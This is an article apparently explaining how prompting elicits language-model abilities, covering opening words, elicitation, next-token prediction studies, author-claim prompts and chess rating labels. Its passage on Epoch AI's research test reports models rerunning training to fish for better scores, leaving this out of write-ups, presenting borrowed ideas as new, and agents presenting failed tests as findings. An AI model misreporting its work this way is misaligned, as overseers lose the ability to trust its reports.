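# Eliciting superhuman capabilities from language models by prompting, including claims of superhuman or future authorship

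## What a prompt does and what counts as superhuman

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. The wording of the prompt can greatly change the quality of the output. Since 2020, people have experimented with prompts to look for better work than a model produces when simply asked. Most of their methods are modest, such as adding worked examples or requesting step-by-step working. Some are much bolder, such as stating that the author of the text has superhuman ability, or supplying the first lines of an article dated years ahead in the hope that the model will write the rest.

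A small example shows what all these methods are for. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) asked a model named Olmo-3-7B how many students a school has if two-thirds of them, or 834 students, take music. They fixed the first word of the reply and let the model write the rest. With "Answer" as the first word, the model stopped after five tokens (words or fragments of words) and gave 1002, which is wrong. With "Okay", it wrote 335 tokens of working and reached the correct answer, 1251.

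"Okay" contains no arithmetic, so it is hard to see how it could have added any ability. The wider results mostly support this. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, opening the reply with a blank line and "Okay" raised the share of correct single attempts from 42% to 78%, even though the prompt asked for a step-by-step solution in both conditions. But when the model had sixteen tries at each problem, it got at least one correct answer on 94% of the problems without the opening and 95% with it. The model could already solve nearly all of these problems, and the opening made it solve them more often. The results on harder problems are less clear. On the AIME 2024 competition, a different model, Qwen3-14B, solved 38% of the problems within sixteen tries without a special opening and 62% with "Alright,". It is unclear whether more tries would have closed that gap.

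In a late stage of Olmo's training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic examples of worked reasoning. To test whether this explains the word's effect on accuracy, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model. Accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening word rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. A phrase can therefore raise scores because of the text that surrounded it in training, regardless of its meaning. If a prompt that calls its author a genius works, the literal claim may not be the reason.

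### Base, post-trained and reasoning models

Language model training begins with next-token prediction. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Good prediction can require real skill. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then starts a worked solution. Continuing it correctly requires some grasp of multiplication.

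A base model, trained only to predict text, treats a prompt as the start of a document and continues it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting such a model as conditioning, which means restricting its predictions to those that fit the text already in the prompt. The continuation may not be what the person wanted. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking the base model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might continue with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because on a random web page such a request could well be one item in a list.

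A post-trained model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions or succeed at tasks. Developers usually format the input as a dialogue in which the request is the user's turn and the model writes the assistant's. Given the same Moon request, OpenAI's post-trained InstructGPT began: "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that post-training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. OpenAI based this on the fact that post-training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, so the argument is weaker for models whose post-training is much larger.

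A reasoning model is a post-trained model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Given the Moon request, it might first work through what a six-year-old knows about rockets and which words to avoid, then write the explanation. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) lists OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 among its examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's developers started from a base model, trained it on thousands of examples of conversational thinking, and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training makes high-scoring attempts more probable.

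Reinforcement learning, among other things, teaches a model to start its answers with useful openings. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, it raised the probability that Qwen3-14B would begin with "Alright," from 4% to 58%. Setting the opening by hand then adds little, so a trick that greatly improves a base model may not help a reasoning model. The reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B, for example, scored 96% on MATH-500 with or without "Okay" as its opening.

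Whether such training also creates new ability is still in dispute. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The untrained version solved all 29 when it had 64 tries at each, but the answers are numbers, and with that many tries faulty working can land on the right one. The paper also found that longer training can add modest improvements of its own. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain an opening word can produce. On 120 competition problems, reinforcement learning had raised a model's single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" raised it to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. Also substituting the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models'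 top choices differed, around 4% of positions, recovered 90% of the gain. Fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" along the way did not reproduce the benefit of those later substitutions. This suggests a limit on prompting, at least for this model, because a prompt sets the start of the work and much of the gain came from choices made in the middle of it.

### Elicitation and the reasons for a poor answer

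Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, tools or further training. A model's default performance is what it achieves on a task without added framing, examples or tools, and it is a poor guide to the most the model can do. *The Elicitation Game*, a comparison of elicitation methods, notes that people have sometimes elicited hidden abilities from models long after their release. There is no sharp line between having an ability and tending to use it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* contrasts capabilities, as skills, with propensities, but concedes that its author cannot distinguish the two precisely.

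There are three reasons why a model might answer badly, and they call for different remedies.

The model may lack the ability, or lack information that the task depends on. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test designed to fail, in which a model saw pairs of poems and was asked only which was better. The "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The paper's elicitation method did no better than random guessing, because the preference was arbitrary and nobody had told the model about it. Real cases are harder to judge. Wang and colleagues found no opening that took another base model, Llama-3.1-8B, above 2% on MATH-500, but four worked examples in the prompt took it to 19%, so the low scores were not simply due to a lack of mathematical ability. A bad answer may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt, which makes it weaker evidence about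 a model's ability than a good answer.

The model may also have the ability and still produce a weaker answer. In February 2026 an example spread on social media: should a person who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on several versions of the prompt, twenty times each. The model never recommended driving when given the question alone, or when told to act as an expert adviser. When the prompt also made it write down the situation and the task before recommending anything, it was right in 17 of 20 trials. The model already had the knowledge it needed to answer the plain question, since it corrected itself 95% of the time when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, though that was a leading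 question.

Two later papers make this success for prompting less impressive. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the same technique's score fell to between 0 and 30% inside a longer prompt like those used in commercial products. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that a model may answer "drive" because the car must come along, or simply because it is biased towards driving. To tell these apart, they paired each question with a near-copy that removed the hidden requirement, such as going to the car wash only to buy a gift card. All ten models they tested sometimes applied the requirement where it did not exist, in 12% to 39% of trials. The researchers then tried three prompts meant to improve reasoning on four of the models. Only one of the twelve combinations gave a reliable improvement, and it was small. They did not test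 Jo's exact prompt, but its score of 17 out of 20 came from a test without this kind of control.

A model can also give a weaker answer because of the order in which it processes text. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models a list of fifty names and then asked for the twenty-fifth. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, was right 21% of the time, but 97% of the time when the researchers pasted the whole prompt in twice. The second copy added no new information, but because these models process text from left to right, it let the model go through the names after it had seen the question. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. Since the model's weights stayed the same, this ability seems better described as revealed than added, though the repetition did give the model a second pass through the text.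 When the researchers asked models to think step by step first, repetition made little difference, with 22 of 28 comparisons ending in ties.

Finally, the model may decline the task or stop before finishing it, as in the five-token reply to the music question. Another opening that Wang and colleagues tried, "Problem", could lead Olmo to restate the question and list the steps of a solution without calculating the answer, and accuracy with it was 6%. Declining is more typical of post-trained models, whose developers train them to refuse some requests. A prompt that overcomes a refusal may greatly improve the output without revealing anything about the upper limit of the model's skill. Longer output does not always help, either. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on a set of 7.7% of benchmark problems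 under standard prompts, and that instructions to be brief made the larger models do better than the smaller ones on that set.

### Four senses of "superhuman"

The word "superhuman" covers at least four different things, and a prompt does not bear on all of them equally.

A model may summarise a long contract in seconds, faster than any person could, but no better than an average lawyer. Speed depends on the hardware, the model and the length of the output, so a prompt affects it mainly by making the reply longer or shorter. In Jo's experiment, the expert role raised the median response time from 4.6 to 7.6 seconds but did not increase the number of correct answers.

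A model can also cover more subjects than any person, answering passably on tax law, organic chemistry and Finnish grammar in the same minute. This breadth comes from the range of documents in its training data. A prompt cannot increase it, but does affect which knowledge the model draws on. A model with this breadth can still fail at very simple tasks, as the list of fifty names shows.

Being better than experts at one narrow task is a stronger claim. Hubinger and colleagues call a system "narrowly superhuman" if it is superior at the level of the individual task, and they hold that running many such systems for a long time does not by itself make them superhuman in a wider sense. The strength of the claim also depends on which humans are in the comparison. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports a task on which pretrained models are "strongly superhuman", but its human baseline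 was five recruited annotators labelling 100 examples, a much lower bar than a field's leading specialists. Still, neither prompting with the annotators' labels nor commercial post-training brought out the models' full ability. On that task, at least, a model had skill above the human baseline that the usual methods left unused. Prompting can elicit superhuman work only if models have such unused skill.

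In the most demanding sense, "superhuman" means able to produce results that no person has produced, such as the first proof of a theorem. No existing document contains such a result, so the model cannot recall it, and a sentence in the prompt cannot supply it. The sentence might still affect whether the model makes a serious attempt and how long it works before giving up.

Prompts meant to elicit work that is better than experts' or entirely new have used three kinds of claim. The first is that the text's author, or the model itself, is an expert, a genius or a superhuman intelligence. The second is that the text was written after the model's training data ends, so that a discovery nobody has yet made would appear in it as already known. The third, a solvability claim, is that an unsolved problem has a solution the model can find.

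## What language models do well without special prompting

Showing that a prompt has made a model superhuman requires knowing how the same model performs on a plain request. By some measures, models already outperform people on plain requests. They also have other superhuman abilities that don't show in the text they write.

### Speed and breadth

A current model will write a scientific paper on almost any subject when asked, with an abstract, methods, results and references, and a short paper takes seconds or minutes. Models have just as large a speed advantage over people on long projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave research questions to AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with software tools. The human researchers who first studied those questions had spent months on them. An agent can read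 and edit a whole paper hundreds of times in a few hours. Two hundred passes in four hours would take 72 seconds each, and a person might get through less than a page in that time.

Language models can also work across many fields without special prompting. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in 33 branches of physics, chemistry and biology. No person has the training to make a serious attempt at all of them. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. So a single model can roughly match specialists across dozens of fields, though the specialists usually got these questions wrong.

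Neither ability guarantees that the content is good. A model asked for a paper will write a results section even if it has run no experiment, because papers have results sections.

### Guessing the next word

Next-token prediction, which training directly targets, is the clearest case of a narrow ability in which language models exceed humans. In 2022 it was still unclear whether people or models were better at it. One presentation gave people a clear lead over GPT-3, but Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found that the human figure had been extrapolated far beyond the data, and they ran two experiments of their own.

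In the first experiment, 60 people played an online game that showed them web text one token at a time and asked them to guess each next token before seeing it. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by the standards of the day, beat every player. Practice did not seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took around five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

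Part of that gap may come from people's unfamiliarity with how models split words into tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, but this filter also removed many rare names, which models recall better than people do.

Language models learn to spread probability over all possible tokens rather than give a single best guess. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well they do this. If a model gave the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log₂ *p*, and perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

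The second experiment estimated people's probabilities from comparisons, because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. In it, 54 people saw a passage with two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by the small model GPT-2, and rated how likely each was to be the real one. Suppose *r*(*x*, *y*) is how many times more likely a person finds token *x* than the correct token *y*. Since all the probabilities must add up to one, the person's probability for *y* is 1 divided by the sum of *r*(*x*, *y*) over every possible *x*. The researchers estimated that sum from the few tokens GPT-2 had generated, correcting for how often it generates each one.

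People did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2 on this measure too. This result is less reliable than the first, because players could choose only eleven levels of confidence and some found the scoring confusing. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that people scored worse partly because they are bad at stating probabilities.

GPT-2 was nevertheless a much worse writer than most of the people it beat at prediction. Writing a coherent sentence requires only one reasonable continuation at each point, while predicting text well requires accurate probabilities for all of them. A good predictor has to allow for the author's likely spelling mistakes, favourite phrases and wrong opinions, none of which would make its own writing better. When it writes, it picks from the continuations it predicts, so a perfect predictor of ordinary web text would write ordinary web text. Readers would see that text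 but not the probabilities, which is where its extra skill lies. Some people conclude that predicting human writers takes more intelligence than being one, an argument that matters for claims about authorship.

However, the 2022 result does not show that this hidden skill is general intelligence. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may have beaten people because they store more facts, and that an excellent next-token predictor could still be bad at planning.

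### Predicting the results of experiments

A more useful prediction is how an experiment will turn out. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues built a test of this, called BrainBench, for *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). They took 200 recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each, changing the outcome but keeping the text coherent. The task was to pick the original from each pair.

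The models averaged 81.4%, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only the people who rated themselves most expert on each item raised the human score to 66.2%.

Memorisation does not seem to explain this. Papers from early 2023 were more likely to have circulated as drafts before training, but the models did no better on them than on later papers. The models also did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, so they must have been using the background and methods in the rest of the abstract.

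Luo and colleagues measured the perplexity of both versions of each abstract and counted the less surprising one as the model's choice, rather than asking the model which was real. A user who typed the question into a chat window would be running a different test. Chat models scored worse than the base models they came from. The researchers suspect that conversational training harms scientific inference, though it may only make a model's probabilities a less accurate measure of its knowledge.

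Later work suggests the ability is less like a scientist's judgement than it first appeared. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. A 2025 follow-up, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, studied combining human and model judgements. It used 100 test cases written by GPT-4, on which the models' lead over people was smaller, because a very large lead can leave people with nothing to add.

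Newer models appear much weaker when asked directly. SciPredict tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and even the best was right only about a quarter of the time. Many of its questions required a number or a written prediction, which is harder than choosing between two abstracts, so the low score doesn't prove that asking directly hides the ability.

A model's probabilities may contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence does not. On BrainBench, models were more likely to be right when the difference in perplexity was larger. In SciPredict, the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they stated, while human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they thought least predictable to about 80% on those they thought most predictable. Having the models write out relevant background knowledge first often made their predictions worse,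 while giving them background chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

Further training can bring out a predictive ability that prompting does not. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two competing AI research ideas had worked better. With the best of ten prompts, GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas, it got 77%. On a harder set of 45 pairs, the trained system scored 64.4% and a majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%.

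Wen and colleagues gave credit only when the model made the same choice with the two ideas in either order. Guessing at random each time would score 25% under that rule, so GPT-4.1 may have had some skill before training, although they call its untrained score no better than random guessing. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5's score only from 45.0% to 53.7%, which also suggests that GPT-4.1 already had some skill. However, training on 6,000 labelled examples can teach a model new skills as well as elicit those it already has.

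### Research that looks finished

Prediction is only a small part of research. The most demanding sense of "superhuman" requires a result that nobody has produced before. When a model attempts this, it can write a paper well enough to hide how little the paper contains.

Peer review is a weak way to tell the difference. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a chain of six AI agents produce a machine learning paper unaided. Three failed when the agents had to carry out or evaluate the idea. The fourth produced a paper that passed both human and AI review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors. Review is inconsistent even at established venues. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, and about half of the accepted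 papers would have been rejected on a second run.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore turned to better-informed judges, researchers who had written papers on the same questions. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and had researchers who wrote those submissions grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access.

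The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled those the human authors had started with.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found nothing, and argued that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both papers also ran over the page limit, and the one on personas had no figures in its main text, while the human version had fifteen.

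The failures are hard to blame on a lack of instructions. After trial runs in which the agents explored too little, the researchers told them to spend a minimum time on exploration. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of it and stopped after five. The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

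Reasoning helped, since earlier runs with it switched off produced much worse writing and shallower literature reviews. Changing the model and the scaffold (the software around the model) did not help. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own scaffold, used up its budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

Two questions are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers for comparison. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which they disclose as a possible bias. The grades were low enough that correcting for a modest bias would not turn them into acceptances.

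Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a numerical target instead of reviewers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method that performed as well as a recently published human method they had never seen. The human method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In this method, a model attempts a task and receives feedback, such as an error message. It then recalculates the probability of each token in its first attempt with the feedback included, and training uses the difference between the new and original probabilities to correct the model.

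Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5 found no improvement.

Both models' write-ups suggested otherwise. The models had rerun nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their working shows that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new.

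By contrast, the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to strengthen a paper. This may be because Epoch's models were trying to raise a score while these agents had to satisfy a sceptical reviewer, but that is a guess, since the models and tasks also differed.

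Newer models in Epoch's test still failed to match the human method, even though their training data probably included it, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method, got several bad results and abandoned it.

Models can produce new science by default. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with more of these pairs than the grid, by a factor that grows as a power of *n*. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote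 a companion paper explaining it.

A general-purpose model produced the proof reported in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). In that article, the mathematician Daniel Litt calls it the first result "produced autonomously by an AI" that he finds exciting in itself. The 2026 proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, is a less clear example of what models do without special prompting, because its prompt did more than state the problem.

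Agents have also had some success in AI research. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat expert humans at improving a fixed measure, such as the speed of training a small language model. Their own agents produced minor findings that interested the original authors. One was that training a model only on the style of misbehaving answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

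### Why some abilities appear unasked

The most obvious difference between the successes and failures above is whether the answer can be checked automatically. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a proof or a program is much easier to score than a choice of research question. Progress has been very fast where scores exist. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch AI's results on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest problems as recently as early 2026, and Fable 5 scored 88%.

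METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar divide in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of them useful. Still, the newest models were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on more practical tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research, and found that the best models met about two-thirds of the requirements.

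Performance also depends on whether a model can finish the task in one pass or has to learn from its mistakes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on METR's checkable tasks, the best models now complete work that takes a person about a week, so length alone is no longer the obstacle. Kirgis's agents could also keep going for days, but they hardly ever dropped a failing plan and started again.

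Some of this weakness comes from default settings. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a player has to work out by playing, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% by letting it keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense its history when that grew too long. The model had been losing its earlier reasoning, and no claim about its intelligence would have fixed that.

However, models sometimes perform poorly even when they have the relevant information. Epoch AI had models play a complex card game repeatedly and take notes, but the models struggled to learn from experience. The testers then gave them all the strategic advice that an experienced player could think of. With this advice, the models achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives out of 21, but still finished well below an expert.

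The last factor is how often a behaviour appears in the training text. Abstracts and reference lists appear in millions of documents, so a model can write them with little prompting. Papers rarely describe the weeks spent on failed ideas, which may be one reason agents write a convincing methods section more readily than they abandon a bad method. Trehan and Chopra list a bias towards training-data defaults among their agents' recurring faults. Kirgis and colleagues suspect a similar cause for the unused budgets, since models learn from human writing how much work fits into an hour and do not seem to allow for how much faster they work.

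These explanations overlap, and none of the studies separates them. School mathematics, for example, is common in training text, easy to score and usually short. But a prompt can help more with some of these factors than with others. A sentence about the author can change which part of the training text the model draws on, which helps only if that text contains better work to imitate or the model has learned to go beyond it. Such a sentence cannot give the model months of practice with feedback, or a memory that its software has switched off.

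## How a claim about the author changes the output

In 2020 dmtea, a user of the forum LessWrong, imagined giving a future language model this text to complete: "I asked the superintelligence how to cure cancer. The superintelligence responded". The post, *Meta Programming GPT*, asked whether the model would write what people imagine a superintelligence would say, probably something vague about genetic engineering, or work out what a real one would say. To do the latter, the model would have to be superintelligent itself.

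The training data contains only people imitating superintelligences, so dmtea thought the vague answer arguably more likely. The post did not rule out the other, because of how language models had progressed at arithmetic. The early model GPT-2 answered "11" when asked for 17 + 244, as if it had learned only that a number follows a sum. Its larger successor seemed to have learned how to add, and could do sums it had never seen. The post calls this "meta-imitation", in which the model copies the type of thinking behind a text instead of the text itself. Perhaps a larger model could also copy the thinking of someone who has never existed, just as people told to form the world's first fire-fighting squad could work out what an ideal firefighter would do.

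This analogy has a gap. Training text contains many correct sums, so learning to add helps a model predict it. But the text contains no answers from a superintelligence, so training never rewards a model for working out what one would say. A reply under the post similarly argued that if you found a web page with that opening, you wouldn't expect the next sentence to be a cure for cancer, and a good predictor shouldn't either.

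The reply suggested imitating an academic paper that describes a cure. dmtea had already proposed something similar, because the word "superintelligence" has many unwanted associations from science fiction. One alternative prompt introduced Robert Riley, "the finest geneticist of the 21st century", and another described a successful experiment on cancer cells and ended just before naming the genes.

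Another forum user later suggested a counterfactual prompt, which describes a world where someone has already solved the problem. In the user's example, experts had disagreed about whether a superhuman AI could be made good for people until a paper by "Smith and Jones" convinced nearly all of them. The text stopped just before describing their approach. The idea was to keep adding details until the text would be hard to explain unless the problem had been solved. When the user tried it, the model proposed building a second AI to act as the first one's "moral compass", which the user thought sounded like a suggestion from the forum itself. The user also noted that a model might give a wrong but convincing answer, or continue the text as science fiction, and so thought the method better suited to problems with checkable answers.

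### A mixture of possible authors

A prompt rarely settles who wrote it. If a model is a good predictor, its output should reflect all the authors who might have done so:

p(text | prompt) = Σₐ p(a | prompt) × p(text | a, prompt)

Here *a* stands for a kind of author, p(a | prompt) is the probability that this kind of author wrote the prompt, and p(text | a, prompt) is the probability that such an author would continue the prompt with that text. The sum runs over every kind of author. A claim about the author affects the output mainly by changing p(a | prompt).

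Hubinger and colleagues describe the model as inferring backwards from the prompt to whatever in the world produced it. They stress that a prompt can establish only that certain words appeared in a document, not that the words are true. For example, a novelist could have written "The superintelligence responded."

The formula is an idealisation, since a model need not contain anything like a list of authors, but it helps estimate how much a label could improve the output. The average quality of the output is the average quality of each author's continuation, weighted by p(a | prompt). The next two examples use invented numbers.

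Suppose that 1,000 training documents claim a superhuman author, and that 999 of them are fiction. On a quality scale from 0 to 100, the fiction averages 40, the same as ordinary writing on the subject, and the one genuine document scores 90. The expected quality with the label is

0.999 × 40 + 0.001 × 90 = 40.05

The label raises expected quality by 0.05 points out of a possible 50. If the fiction averaged 35, because novelists know less medicine than the people who usually write about it, expected quality would fall to about 35.06, so the label would make the output worse.

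Now take a model trained on chess games with the players' ratings written at the top. Chess ratings, often called Elo ratings, estimate strength from results. They run from about 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest, and a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%. Suppose the average player in the data is rated 1500, and that a header of 2500 is true in 99 games out of 100, with an average player behind the false one. The expected strength with the header is

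0.99 × 2500 + 0.01 × 1500 = 2490

This header gains 990 of a possible 1,000 points. The "superhuman" label fails in the other example because it was almost never true in the training data.

More evidence in the prompt could compensate for the weak label. The odds that the author is really superhuman start at 1 to 999. If the prompt also includes a passage that a real superhuman author would be 100 times as likely to write as a novelist would, the odds rise to 100 to 999, or about 9%, and the expected quality rises to 44.5. A second passage, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise the probability to 91% and the expected quality to 85.5.

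It is hard to find passages that make a claimed author much more likely to be real than fictional. A user can add a famous journal and admiring colleagues, but a novelist can too, so these details barely change the odds. The Smith and Jones prompt has this weakness. A correct, difficult and original argument would change the odds a great deal, but a user who could write one would need much less help.

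A chess player's moves are evidence of their skill. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) tested whether a model estimates skill from the moves. The paper used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state, to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe did significantly better on the trained model than on a randomly initialised one, so the model had apparently learned to estimate skill in order to predict moves. If a game's header gives a rating of 2500 but the first ten moves are a beginner's, the moves give such a model evidence that the rating is wrong.

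Even when the model fully accepts a label, the label's effect is limited, because p(text | a, prompt) is the model's own estimate of what the author would write. The figure of 90 in the first example holds only if the model can produce work of that quality. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that worked examples in a prompt often locate a task the model has already learned rather than teach it a new one. A claim about the author can likewise locate only an ability the model already has.

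### Predictors and imitators

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, rejected a common argument that a model trained on human text can't have abilities that the people who wrote the text lack. According to that argument, imitating people gives a model no reason to become smarter than them.

Yudkowsky's main point is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. If a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors, the person who made the list only had to multiply. A model predicting the page has to factor each product, which can be extremely hard. Similarly, a scientist writing a results section reports what happened, but a predictor has to know how the experiment came out. People make typing errors without trying, while predicting the exact error takes detailed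 knowledge of the person. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can reproduce someone's mistakes perfectly without being as error-prone as they are. Training therefore keeps rewarding better prediction after a model passes human level. He did not think the models of the time had reached that point.

Most of the critical replies accepted that the task has no human ceiling but disputed how much this tells us about real models. One pointed out that human brains also predict what their senses will report, a task with no upper limit either. Brains and models both have limited resources, and they use them where each bit of effort improves prediction the most. A model would gain very little from learning to factor huge numbers, because this would help it predict only a few web pages.

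Another reply used a variant of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's encrypted move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the games is no sign that a player can do that. Similarly, the difficulty of perfect prediction is weak evidence of what a model that predicts imperfectly can do.

The same critic asked a question that matters more for prompting, which is whether a model forecasts a news story better by predicting it directly or by predicting how a person would reason about it step by step and what they would conclude. If the second forecast is better, much of the model's useful ability comes from copying steps that people take. The critic expected each approach to be better in some ways and thought that only experiments could show how much each contributes. If most of the ability comes from copying human steps, a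 "superhuman author" label is unlikely to help much, because no such author has written any steps for the model to copy.

Models predict the next token better than people do, and they beat neuroscientists at telling real abstracts from altered ones. But a prompt elicits a hidden skill only when the likely continuation depends on it. A model that could factor huge numbers would do so when given the list of products, because the correct factors are the likely continuation. Given a story about a genius who factors numbers in her head, the same model should predict what a novelist would write, and those factors may be wrong because novelists seldom check them.

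### Labels that tracked quality in training

Chess allows a fair test of labels because games come with ratings and anyone can measure how well a model plays. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model, Allie, on 91 million fast games from Lichess, each beginning with both players' ratings. They then tested several versions of Allie and an earlier model, Maia, in a total of 7,483 online games against 2,412 people.

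In the simplest version, the researchers set the label to the opponent's rating and let Allie choose moves at the frequencies it predicted. Allie performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100, and at 2136 against players rated around 2500. Changing the label therefore raised its strength by about 1,000 points without changing the model. Any claim about genius would probably have a much smaller effect. The result fits the second worked example, in which the label was nearly always true.

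Against the strongest players, however, Allie fell more than 350 points short of its label, scoring only 11.1% against those rated above 2400. The expert label was not enough without the kind of calculation that experts do. When the researchers let Allie search, simulating possible continuations before each move, it performed at 2528 against the same group. The search used about 50 simulations per move on average, with more in positions where a person would think for longer.

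Labels can also work when they are part of an ordinary written prompt. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) connected a text encoder to a strong chess network and trained the combined model on human games, with prompts that described the players and openings. As the rating in the prompt rose, the probabilities of different moves shifted fairly smoothly. Small changes in wording could also noticeably alter the play, so the model responds to more than the literal claim.

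A model may not use chess players' ratings even if they are in its training data. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes a language model whose training data covered a wide range of ratings, but changing the rating in its prompt made little difference to the quality of its moves. The paper suggests that the model may have learned one average way of playing for all ratings.
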